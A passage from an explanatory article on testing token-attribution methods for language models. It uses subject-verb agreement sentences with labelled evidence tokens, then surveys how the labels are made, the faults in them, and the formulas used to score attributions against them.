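# Testing token-attribution methods on language tasks with labelled evidence

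## Attribution methods and the agreement test

Token-attribution methods explain a language model's prediction by giving each token in the input text a score, which should measure that token's contribution to the prediction. A token is the unit a language model reads and predicts, either a word or a piece of one. Papers also call these scores saliency or relevance, and often show them as a heatmap, with the text shaded word by word. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives the example of a blogger whose post an automatic system removes as offensive, and who may want to know which words triggered the removal.

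Many methods produce such scores, and they often disagree. The agreement test is one attempt to find out which methods to trust. It uses sentences in which grammar determines which word should matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, regardless of "cabinet". So if a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a good method should give "keys" the highest score. This assumes that the model used "keys" to choose the verb, which it may not have done.

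### From a text to a logit

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nearly all current ones are Transformers, a neural network design from 2017, and most learn by predicting the next token in a very large amount of text. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that the network's predictions are no better than chance at first. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the actual next token and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error it would make in the same context. The training doesn't explicitly teach grammatical categories such as nouns. Tokens can also be parts of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".

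What happens inside is mostly addition, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Take the prefix "The keys to the cabinet", and suppose that each word is one token. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each of the five tokens; this vector is the token's embedding. Layer by layer it then adds further vectors to a running total at each position. Attention blocks compute some of these additions, and they bring in information from earlier positions. Feed-forward blocks compute the rest, each working on one position at a time. After the last layer the model multiplies the running total at the final position by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per candidate, the logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

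$$P(w) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_w}}{\sum_v e^{\text{logit}_v}}$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the ratio of two candidates' probabilities. The logarithm of P(are)/P(is) is therefore the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If those logits are 9 and 7, the model gives "are" about 7.4 times the probability of "is", whatever the other tokens' logits are.

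In the example, the model predicts the verb from the vector at the final position, "cabinet", which is the wrong noun for the verb to agree with. The grammatical number of "keys" can affect the verb only if attention has carried that information to "cabinet".

### Three formulas, and methods that split the logit

Three of the simplest attribution methods each have a one-line definition. The definitions here follow Yin and Neubig (2022), *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. In them, $x_i$ is the embedding of the i-th token, $x$ is the whole input, and $q(y \mid x)$ is the logit of a candidate token $y$.

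Gradient norm starts from the gradient of the logit with respect to one embedding, $g(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\, q(y \mid x)$. The gradient lists, for each number in the embedding, how fast the logit would change if that number moved a little. The score adds up the absolute values:

$$S_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g(x_i) \rVert_1$$

It can never be negative, so it cannot tell a word that pushes towards "are" from a word that pushes against it.

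Gradient times input takes the same gradient and forms its dot product with the embedding:

$$S_{GI}(x_i) = g(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

This score can be positive or negative. One can read it as an estimate, based only on the slope, of how much the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

Erasure does the experiment that gradient times input estimates. It sets the embedding to zero, runs the model again on the damaged input $x_{\neg i}$, and takes the difference:

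$$S_E(x_i) = q(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x_{\neg i})$$

Erasure requires an extra run of the model for every token, while a gradient method needs one backward pass for the whole sentence. Poerner and colleagues distinguish two ways to erase a word, deleting it and replacing it with a blank vector, which can give different scores.

Gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure can disagree even on a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose that each embedding is a single number and the logit is 3a + 0.5b, with a = 0.1 for the first token and b = 4 for the second. Gradient norm scores the tokens 3 and 0.5, so it ranks the first higher. Gradient times input and erasure both score them 0.3 and 2, so they rank the second higher. The rankings differ because gradient norm measures how sensitive the logit is to each token, while the other two measure how much each token contributes to it.

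When the model is nonlinear, gradient methods can miss a contribution entirely. For example, if the logit is 2a when a < 1 and 2 when a ≥ 1, the slope at a = 3 is zero, so both gradient methods give the token a score of zero. Erasure gives it 2, the entire logit. Gradients underrate inputs that have pushed part of a network into a flat region like this. Integrated gradients, a later method, is designed to correct this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. In this example it gives the token 2, the same score as erasure.

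Decomposition methods divide the logit into parts that sum to it. In an illustration from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), the vectors at two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the prediction "time". The word "upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6 logits. LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit are all decomposition methods. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that such methods explain the logit, while gradients explain only its derivatives, but that they make the parts sum to the logit by treating some of the network's components as if they were linear.

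### Agreement and attractors

An English verb in the third person present agrees in number with the head of its subject, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". Any number of words can separate the two. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" as a basic example. A program that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly write "is".

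An attractor is a noun, like "cabinet", that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. In "The roses in the vase by the chairs are red", "vase" is an attractor but "chairs" is not, because "chairs" is plural like "roses" and a model that wrongly matched the verb to it would still produce "are". The term comes from research on human speech, since people also sometimes make the verb agree with the wrong noun.

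Linzen and colleagues were not studying attribution, but whether a network with no built-in grammar could learn a rule that depends on sentence structure. They tested LSTMs, which predate the Transformer and read a sentence one word at a time. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off just before a present-tense verb, and had the network predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. A language model predicts words rather than a singular or plural label, so for language models they compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of the original verb. On the running example, the model passes if P(are) > P(is). The original text supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to identify the subject.

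Linzen and colleagues trained networks directly on the singular-or-plural question, and these had an error rate of only 0.83%. But a network given only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, had an error rate of just 4.2%, so most naturally occurring sentences hardly require grammar. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the directly trained network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, and with four attractors it reached 17.6%. Always agreeing with the most recent noun would fail on every one of these sentences. The plain language model did much worse, with an error rate of 6.78% overall and below-chance accuracy on the hardest sentences. A far larger language model from Google made errors on 28.5% of sampled sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to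 acquire the agreement rule.

Two years later, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues contradicted that conclusion in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018). They ran the same diagnostic and found that LSTMs do learn agreement if they have enough capacity. By 2019, as Millière recounts, Yoav Goldberg had shown that BERT, an early Transformer, was nearly perfect on the task, with no noticeable decline as the number of attractors increased.

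This improvement was necessary for testing attribution methods. If a model gets "are" right only by luck, there is little to check an explanation against. But a model that gets it right despite several attractors in a row must be picking up the number from somewhere, most likely the subject. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how to locate the internal parts of a model that carry out a task, still uses the agreement task. It gives models prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold" and compares the logits of "is" and "are". It pairs each prompt with one that differs only in the subject's number, such as "The curtain near the scaffold", which reverses the right answer.

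### Why a known answer was attractive

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) opens with a Transformer's prediction of the next word, "are", after the prefix "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". The plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave three different heatmaps for this prediction, but a user who saw only one of them would not suspect a problem.

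Disagreement between attribution methods is widespread. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation fell below 0.5 between methods that practitioners widely treat as interchangeable. (A value of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.) Some of this disagreement may come from the methods' consistent biases towards particular words or positions in the text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines six methods for such biases and finds that using a more modern model does not necessarily reduce them.

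The raw figure is easy to overinterpret, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that many of the compared methods compute different quantities, as in the 3a + 0.5b model above, so agreement between them would be surprising. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output over the same units, with the same definition of a blank input and enough computation, before reporting a real conflict. Still, a user who wants to know which words mattered gets several answers and has no way to choose between them.

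Examining the network's internals does not settle the matter either. Ferrando and colleagues show that the logit is an exact sum of what each attention and feed-forward component adds to the running total, plus a term for the embedding at the final position. But this sum divides the logit among components, and after the first layer the vector at "cabinet" may already contain information from "keys" and "The". Dividing such a mixture among the words requires a convention. Suppose the network multiplies 2 from one word by 3 from another to get 6. Erasing either word removes all 6, so erasure credits the two words with 12 in total. Arras and colleagues describe one decomposition rule that assigns all 6 to one factor and another that assigns 3 to each. Both rules give credits that sum to 6, so the total provides no reason to prefer one over the other.

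Poerner and colleagues considered using human judgement as the standard, but objected that it is costly and, more fundamentally, that a good explanation should reflect what the model responds to, which may not be what a person would pick. In their example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier could easily learn it as a sign of electronics. One of the methods they tested marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not. Scoring against the annotator would therefore penalise the method for an explanation that was probably correct.

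Subject-verb agreement seemed to avoid both problems. Grammar, rather than an annotator's opinion, determines which word controls the verb, and a parser can find that word automatically. Poerner and colleagues therefore proposed that when a model correctly predicts whether the verb is singular or plural, a successful attribution method should give the subject the highest score. The basic procedure has stayed the same since. Arras and colleagues compute the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, use the method being tested to distribute that difference over the input tokens, and check how much of it is assigned to the subject.

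### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. What a good result in this test is evidence of depends on this distinction. A token attribution is plausible to the extent that it agrees with the words people expect the model to rely on, and faithful to the extent that it agrees with the words the model does rely on. A heatmap that shades "keys" darkest is plausible to anyone who knows English, but it is faithful only if the model used "keys" to produce "are".

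An explanation can be plausible but entirely unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but every heatmap would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

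They doubt that any method will ever be faithful without exception, since an explanation is an approximation and must lose something. They suggest asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a region of inputs. They also advise against using human-provided labels to test faithfulness at all, which is a difficulty for a test that compares scores with a labelled subject.

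### Five premises

People who run the agreement test usually want to conclude that a method is faithful. They observe that it ranks words like "keys" first in thousands of sentences, infer that it tracks what the model uses, and then trust it on texts where the evidence isn't labelled. This argument needs five premises. The first four support the claim that the method is faithful on agreement, and the fifth extends it to everything else.

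1. The label names the right token. In the running example this means that the dataset marks "keys" and not "cabinet", and that it does equally well on long newspaper sentences with several clauses and several verbs.

2. The alignment score, the number that sums up how well an attribution matches the label, measures what it should. A method that singles out "keys" should get a higher number than one that spreads its scores about, and the ranking of methods should not hinge on an arbitrary choice of formula.

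3. The quantity explained is the agreement decision. The scores have to concern the choice of "are" over "is". The logit of "are" also reflects everything else that makes "are" a likelier continuation than "yesterday" or "of", and a method that explains all of this at once is answering a broader question than the one the label addresses.

4. The model uses the labelled token. Grammar says that "keys" determines the verb for a competent writer of English. The premise is that the model's own computation depends on "keys" as well. If it depended on some other cue, a faithful method would point to that cue and lose marks for it.

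5. Success carries over to other behaviour. A method that finds the subject of a verb a few words back must also find what matters when the evidence is scattered over a page, or when part of the input is text that the model itself has just written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns that a score on a model's own earlier output does not answer a question about the user's prompt, a complication that a one-word prediction after "The keys to the cabinet" never raises.

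## How the evidence tokens are labelled

An agreement test needs a label on the token that determines the verb's number, and raw text doesn't have one. Researchers have taken these labels from automatic parsers, the templates that generated the sentences, and hand-annotated corpora.

### Parsed Wikipedia sentences

A dependency parser is a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and names the relation. It should link "keys" to "are" as the verb's nominal subject. Linzen and colleagues used a parser to annotate their Wikipedia sentences, and Poerner and colleagues took the position of each subject from those annotations. This gave them about 1.4 million correct predictions to explain, without manual work.

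In most of these sentences the subject is too easy to find. Poerner and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the word directly before the verb, and it picked the subject about two thirds of the time. A method that always gave that word the highest score would therefore do reasonably well on this set.

Arras and colleagues therefore started from 29,985 Wikipedia sentences, drawn from the same source, that Goldberg released in 2019. Each has between one and four attractors. They removed 46 sentences whose verb looks the same in the singular and the plural. They then ran spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, and removed 1,005 sentences in which its parser found no nominal subject for the verb and another 148 in which its tagger did not recognise the verb as present tense. This left 28,786 sentences.

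The labels then had to fit each model's tokens. Arras and colleagues discarded sentences in which either verb form takes up more than one token, because the test compares one logit per form. If a subject spans several tokens, all of them count as evidence. For GPT-2, 85% of the 28,602 remaining sentences have one evidence token and 12% have two. GPT-2 gets only the words before the verb, 11 tokens on average. BERT predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides, so it gets the whole sentence, about 30 tokens. Words after the verb can also indicate its number, as "friends" does in "The boys near the tree are friends", but the labels don't count them as evidence.

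The sentences come from Wikipedia, so they have the variety of real human writing. Some also contain misspellings and bad grammar, and the parser introduces further errors. Arras and colleagues acknowledge these errors but believe they have no noticeable effect on comparisons between methods.

### Templates

A template is a sentence pattern with slots that a program fills from word lists. Marvin and Linzen used templates to build a large set of sentences in 2018. One sentence begins "the consultant that loves the parents" and needs a singular verb. Since the program put each noun in its slot, simple rules can recover the subject without a parser. Ding and Koehn used the parts of this set with the most confusing nouns, so that every item has exactly one singular and one plural noun.

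This control reduces the variety of examples. Ding and Koehn got only 6,280 from the original set of 249,760, because many sentences differ only in the verb or its object and become duplicates once the text stops before the verb.

BLiMP, from 2020, covers much more grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ slightly, with one acceptable and the other not. The sentences tend to be short and odd, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". In each of the nine BLiMP sets that *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* uses, the average distance from the evidence to the predicted word is between 1 and 4 tokens. In the Wikipedia sentences that the paper also uses, the average is 8 tokens with one attractor and 16 with four.

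BLiMP records which sentence of a pair is acceptable, but not which word makes it so. Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find that word for five grammatical phenomena:

| Phenomenon | Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | Evidence token | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Katherine can't help herself / himself | Katherine | Every earlier token that refers to the same person or thing as the pronoun |
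| Argument structure | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | respected | The main verb |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | this | The determiner attached to the noun |
| Negative polarity items | Even these trucks have often / ever slowed | Even | The word "even" |
| Subject-verb agreement | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | sketch | The subject of the verb |

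In the second row, "respected" counts as evidence because only something animate can respect Amanda. The rules use spaCy to find the main verb, the determiner and the subject, and a second program to work out what each pronoun refers to. Software errors can therefore enter the labels even though the sentences come from templates. Yin and Neubig designed the rules for BLiMP and warn that the rules may not work on other data.

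### Corpora annotated by hand

The Penn Treebank is a collection of English text, much of it from newspapers, in which people have marked the parts of speech and the sentence structure. Its sentences are natural and reliably labelled, but few of them make good test items. Ding and Koehn required at least one noun before the verb that differs from the subject in number (singular or plural). They excluded cases where the verb directly follows its subject, or where every such noun comes more than ten words before the subject. Only 1,448 cases from 49,168 sentences met these conditions.

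Hand annotation also covers only what the annotators set out to record. Ding and Koehn wanted to test whether methods find the person that "he" or "she" refers to. They used CoNLL-2012, a corpus of documents that marks which phrases refer to the same thing. It came with gender information, but they could not find documentation for it, so they inferred gender from linked pronouns and from titles such as "Mr.". When a phrase had exactly two words, they assumed it was a name and used a program that guesses gender from names. They inspected the results and judged most of them correct. After filtering, they had 586 passages from 2,280 documents. The passages are often several hundred words long, a length no template set offers, but their labels are partly guesses.

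### The subject, or every noun with the right number

Ding and Koehn labelled nouns by grammatical number rather than using the subjects marked in the Penn Treebank. They put every noun with the same number as the verb into a "cue set" and every noun with the opposite number into a second set. A method passes if its highest score in the cue set exceeds its highest score in the other set.

One of their sentences shows how permissive the labelling is. It begins with individual investors who speculate in stocks and breaks off after "those investors often", where a plural verb should follow. Only the last "investors" is the subject of that verb, but the cue set contains eight plural nouns, including "candidates" and "problems" from an earlier clause, so a method that scored "candidates" highest would pass.

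This permissiveness is useful because a model might pick up the plural from several nouns at once, and a label on the subject alone would penalise a method for reporting that accurately. The cue set also works for wrong predictions, where a subject label doesn't help. If a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", "cabinet" is the likely cause, so Ding and Koehn reverse the test and expect the method to score "cabinet" above "keys".

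But passing on the cue set doesn't show that a method has found the subject. In another of their examples, the model correctly predicts a singular verb for a sentence about the fact that something happened two years ago "and there was a recovery". All three methods they tested give the highest cue score to "recovery", so they pass on the cue set, but they would fail if only the subject, "fact", were labelled. We can't tell from either label whether the model relied on "recovery" or all three methods are wrong.

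Poerner and colleagues reported both kinds of score. Their baseline, which always chose the word before the verb, succeeded 66 to 67% of the time when only the subject counted as correct, and 76 to 77% when any noun with the right grammatical number did. The choice of label alone raised the baseline's score by ten points, so scores from the two kinds of test shouldn't be compared directly.

### When the label names the wrong noun

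The clearest known labelling fault is in the Wikipedia part of *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. Arras and colleagues found that its labels marked the first subject in the sentence, whether or not it was the subject of the verb in question. In "The guide says the keys to the cabinet are missing", such a label would mark "guide" as the evidence for "are". A method that correctly ranked "keys" first would be penalised.

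ALTI-Logit, the decomposition method introduced in that paper, got a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with the faulty labels. (This score averages 1 divided by the rank of the highest-placed evidence token, so 1 is perfect.) Arras and colleagues measured 0.81 on their own set. They attribute the gap to the faulty labels, but they did not rescore the old sentences with corrected labels. The two samples also differ, and the 0.81 includes only sentences on which the model predicted the verb correctly.

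A rough calculation shows how common the fault would have to be. Suppose that the method scores 0.81 where the label is right and 0.3 where it is wrong, which is about what random scores earned on the old sentences. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, then

$$0.81\,(1-p) + 0.3\,p = 0.60$$

which gives $p \approx 0.41$. Two labels in five would have to be wrong for the fault to explain the whole gap. That is possible in encyclopaedia prose, where verbs often sit in a second or third clause, but it is a lot. Differences between the samples probably explain some of the gap.

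Gradient times input changed little, from 0.30 on the old sentences with one attractor to 0.35 on the new set, and was close to chance both times. This is expected, because wrong labels lower a good method's score towards chance but have little effect on a method already there. Random errors therefore shrink the differences between methods but should not change their ranking, which supports the view of Arras and colleagues that parser noise is tolerable. Marking the first subject is a more serious error, because it favours any method that tends to score early tokens highly.

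### Second cues

Some labelling errors occur even when the parse is correct. Poerner and colleagues give the example "few if any events in history", which needs the verb "are". A parser would identify "events" as the subject, but a model could also use "few" to tell that the verb must be plural. Poerner and colleagues accept that their labels are imperfect and that absolute scores deserve some suspicion, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid.

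That defence is weaker here than it is for parser noise. If the model does use "few", the label penalises faithful methods and rewards any method that highlights the subject whatever the model uses. This can change how the methods rank, because the error lowers the scores of the best methods most.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* leaves out two of the BLiMP agreement sets that Yin and Neubig used, because a large fraction of their sentences begin with a quantifier, as in "Many people have" and "Most associations buy". In these sentences, the model could take the number from either the quantifier or the noun.

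Removing them doesn't solve the problem, though. In the paper's leading example, "A report about the Impressionists has", "A" is singular, as is "report". The paper also kept the BLiMP set for pronoun number, which includes "Many teenagers were helping themselves". "Many" and "were" both show the plural there, but only "teenagers" is labelled as evidence. Sentences built from templates have the same problem. In "the consultant that loves the parents", "loves" is singular because "consultant" is, so it also shows the number of the upcoming verb.

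Some English subjects contain only one word that shows their number. In "The keys to the cabinet", only "keys" shows the plural, because "the" has the same form in the singular and the plural and a prepositional phrase contains no verb. When a second cue is unavoidable, one can mark both words as evidence, but a model that can make its prediction from either word alone may not change it when one of them is removed.

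A label can also mark the word that supplies the answer but omit the word that determines which answer is correct. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* adds a task with sentences like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the model should continue with "Evelyn". The label marks the earlier "Evelyn", but the second "Lee" rules out "Lee" as the answer. If that word were "Evelyn" instead, the natural answer would be "Lee". ALTI-Logit's perfect score on this task shows that it identifies the name the model should copy, but not whether it also identifies the reason for choosing that name over the other.

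### Evidence that is missing from the text

The rule for "even" raises a harder problem. A negative polarity item is a word such as "ever" that is acceptable only in certain contexts, typically after a negative. For example, "No trucks have ever slowed" is acceptable, but "These trucks have ever slowed" is not. Linguists call the word that makes "ever" acceptable, here "no", its licensor.

In the BLiMP pair, "Even these trucks have often slowed" is acceptable and "Even these trucks have ever slowed" is not. Yin and Neubig mark "even" as the evidence because, they say, it can appear in the acceptable sentence but not in the unacceptable one. They also call "even" the negative polarity item, although that item is "ever". The label is wrong because deleting "even" doesn't change which sentence is acceptable. "These trucks have often slowed" is still acceptable, and "These trucks have ever slowed"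 is still not. "Often" is preferable because the sentence has no licensor for "ever", and no token represents that absence.

One can defend the label by comparing "even" with "only". "Only these trucks have ever slowed" is acceptable because "only" is a licensor. Whether "even" is evidence therefore depends on what replaces it, since "only" would change the answer and a blank would not. Erasure compares each word with a blank, so if the model follows the grammar, a faithful erasure score for "even" should be close to zero. Under the label, that score would count as a failure.

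The measured scores are hard to interpret for this reason. On GPT-2 small, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* reports 0.42 for ALTI-Logit on the "even" set, well below the 0.60 that random scores get on such short sentences. On GPT-2 XL the same method scores 0.71, above chance. Gradient norm scores about 0.8 on both models. ALTI-Logit's low score doesn't show that it fails on the small model, since a low rank for "even" may be correct. Gradient norm's high scores are also weak evidence, because "even" opens the sentence in these examples, and a method that overrates the first word would score well regardless of which words the model used. The set still makes up a ninth of the paper's BLiMP average.

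Choosing a different token would not fix this label. Attribution methods score the words that are present, so a test that requires one of those words to be the answer does not suit cases where the reason is a missing word. Such sets are best left out, or used only with an explicit substitution, such as replacing "even" with "only".

### Whether speakers accept the pairs

A label on a minimal pair also assumes that speakers accept one sentence and reject the other. If they don't, no token can be evidence for that judgement. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, examined 348 BLiMP pairs, each judged by about 20 crowd workers. For 19 of them (5.5%), no more than half of the workers chose the sentence that BLiMP marks as acceptable. In a similar set for Quebec French, with twelve native speakers judging each pair, the same was true of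 6.6% of 1,693 pairs. Tang and Qu caution that such pairs aren't necessarily invalid, since speakers may differ by dialect. The BLiMP sample has only about five pairs of each type, too few to estimate an error rate for agreement pairs alone.

One of the disputed French pairs does concern agreement. The set marks "La majorité des amis de Pierre organisent une fête" ("The majority of Pierre's friends are organising a party"), with a plural verb, as acceptable and the same sentence with the singular "organise" as unacceptable. The judges split evenly. A parser would correctly mark the singular "majorité" as the subject, but the plural verb takes its number from "amis", so the evidence label is on the wrong token even though the parse is right. English has the same construction in "A number of keys are missing".

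Human judges are slow and expensive, so benchmark builders may want to use language models to check the pairs instead. Tang and Qu tested this by asking Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the better sentence in each BLiMP pair. The models agreed with the human majority 94 to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9 to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. These catch rates are imprecise because there were only 19 rejected pairs. Since most labels are right, a checker that accepts nearly all of them will agree with people often but miss most of the errors.

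The models also rejected good pairs, especially ones that other models tended to get wrong. In the study's main filter, Gemini rated each sentence separately, and a pair was flagged unless the intended sentence got the higher rating. Tang and Qu then tested ten smaller open models on the pairs that people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs than on the rest, and 13.4 points lower when the experiment was repeated in Dutch. The models also did worse on pairs that a single human judge flagged, but the gap was smaller, at 13.7 points in the English and French data. Filtering with a language model therefore removes many items that people find clear and models get wrong.

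The effect on an attribution test depends on which predictions it includes. Arras and colleagues score only correct predictions, so they would discard many of these items anyway. Ding and Koehn also explain mistakes, so a test like theirs would lose some of its most useful cases. The judges, whether people or models, see only whole sentences and don't check the evidence token, so they could approve every "even" and "ever" pair without anyone noticing that the label on "even" is doubtful.

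### Languages with richer morphology

All the labelled sets described so far are in English, where a present-tense verb shows little more than whether its subject is singular or plural. Ding and Koehn hoped to extend their tests to languages with more inflection, and Poerner and colleagues noted that parsers and taggers for many languages could generate the labels. Tang and Qu mention sets of minimal pairs for Russian, Dutch and Quebec French, and a collection that covers more than a hundred languages. These sets test whether a model prefers the right sentence. An attribution test would also need rules like those of Yin and Neubig to mark the words that determine which sentence is right.

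Those rules needed changes for French and Russian. In French, the article can show number as well as the noun, so "les clés du placard" ("the keys to the cupboard") has a second plural cue in "les" that English "the" doesn't provide. In Russian, adjectives agree with their nouns, and past-tense verbs agree with a singular subject in gender, which adds another contrast to test. Russian nouns also change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so the form of a word like "cabinet" often shows that it can't be the subject. This makes an attractor less likely to cause an error, but it also makes the attractor's ending a piece of evidence that a label on the subject alone would miss.

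## How an attribution is scored against the labels

To compare methods, a test needs a formula that turns an attribution and its label into one number. Researchers use about ten such formulas, and they can disagree about which of two attributions is better. Suppose that a model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", that each word is one token, and that two methods give these invented scores:

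| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribution B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The only evidence token is "keys". A looks like the better explanation because it gives "keys" its highest score, while B gives its highest score to "to". Most of the formulas rank A above B, but some rank them equally and one ranks B higher.

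### Scores based on the ranking

In the pointing game, which comes from computer vision, an attribution scores 1 if its highest-scoring token is evidence and 0 otherwise. Attribution A scores 1 and B scores 0. A more lenient version gives a score of 1 if any of the top k tokens is evidence. Arras and colleagues use k = 2, and both attributions then score 1.

Poerner and colleagues report two hit rates. The first counts a hit when the top-ranked token is the subject, and the second when it is any noun that matches the predicted verb in number. In their example "the link provided by the editor above", the model predicts a singular verb. An attribution that ranks "link" first is a hit under both, while one that ranks "editor" first is a hit only under the second. For wrong predictions, they use only the second.

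The test that Ding and Koehn use compares only the nouns in the cue set C with those of the opposite number, the attractor set A. When the model is right, an attribution S passes if

$$\max_{w \in C} S(w) > \max_{w \in A} S(w)$$

When the model is wrong, the inequality reverses. In the example, C contains "keys" and A contains "cabinet", so both attributions pass. B passes even though it gives "to" twice the weight of "keys", because "to" is in neither set. Ding and Koehn acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining the test with others that take every word into account.

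The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, gives partial credit for a near miss. It averages the reciprocal rank over all sentences:

$$RR = \frac{1}{\min_{i \in E} \text{rank}(i)}$$

Here E is the set of evidence tokens. A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. The MRR depends mostly on the top few places. Falling from first to second lowers the score by 0.5, while falling from fifth to tenth lowers it by only 0.1.

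Yin and Neubig also report "probes needed", the number of tokens someone would have to check, going down the ranking, to find the evidence. Their results include values below 1, so the count must leave out the evidence token itself. That gives 0 for A and 1 for B, and lower is better. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* drops this score as redundant with MRR. The two usually agree, but not always. On the BLiMP sentences with a distracting noun, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", erasure on GPT-2 needs about as many probes as a random ranking (1.92 against 1.94), but its MRR is clearly lower (0.43 against 0.49). This can happen when a method tends to put the subject in the middle of the ranking, because MRR drops a lot when the subject misses first place and rises only a little when it avoids last place.

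Reciprocal rank ignores every evidence token after the best-placed one. Average precision counts them all. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, define it as

$$AP = \sum_{k=1}^{T} (R_k - R_{k-1})\, P_k$$

where T is the number of tokens, R_k (recall) is the share of the evidence tokens that appear in the top k, and P_k (precision) is the share of the top k that is evidence. Recall rises only when the ranking reaches an evidence token, so the other terms are zero. With one evidence token at rank r, the sum is 1/r, the same as the reciprocal rank. The two differ when there are more. If two evidence tokens rank first and fourth, the reciprocal rank is 1, but average precision is ½ · 1 + ½ · 2/4 = 0.75.

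### Scores based on size and sign

A ranking doesn't show whether the top token received slightly more weight than the next or nearly all of the weight. Poerner and colleagues give an example in which two attributions both get a hit, but one is "cleaner" because it concentrates on fewer words. Some scores therefore use the attribution values themselves.

The dot product adds up the scores of the evidence tokens:

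$$S \cdot E = \sum_{i \in E} S_i$$

This gives 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. Multiplying every score in an attribution by ten also multiplies its dot product by ten, so comparing methods requires a common scale. Yin and Neubig evidently use one. Their random baseline draws each score between 0 and 1, so without rescaling, its dot product would average 0.5 for a single evidence token in a sentence of any length. They report values as low as 0.15 for this baseline on their longer sentences.

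Relevance mass accuracy solves the problem of scale by taking a share. It divides the positive scores on the evidence by all the positive scores:

$$RMA = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} \max(S_i, 0)}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} \max(S_i, 0)}$$

This fraction is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.625 for A and 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) ≈ 0.333 for B. The fraction ignores negative scores, so A gets no credit for marking "cabinet" as evidence against "are".

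The relevance mass also depends on how a method turns a gradient into a score. If A's three positive scores were squared, their order would stay the same but the relevance mass would rise from 0.625 to 0.25/0.30 ≈ 0.83. For their plain gradient method, Arras and colleagues tried both a sum of absolute values and a sum of squares and reported the better results. This favours the method, since someone without labels couldn't make the same choice.

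Per-token accuracy treats the attribution as a yes-or-no classification of every token. An evidence token counts as correct if its score is above zero, and any other token if its score is zero or below. A has "keys", "the" and "cabinet" correct, so its accuracy is 3/5 = 0.6. B has every token correct except "to", so its accuracy is 0.8, even though "to" is its highest-scoring token.

The full results are below, with the average that random scores would earn on the same five tokens:

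| Score | A | B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, top token | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hit, top two tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Hit on a noun with the predicted number | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cue against attractor | pass | pass | 0.5 |
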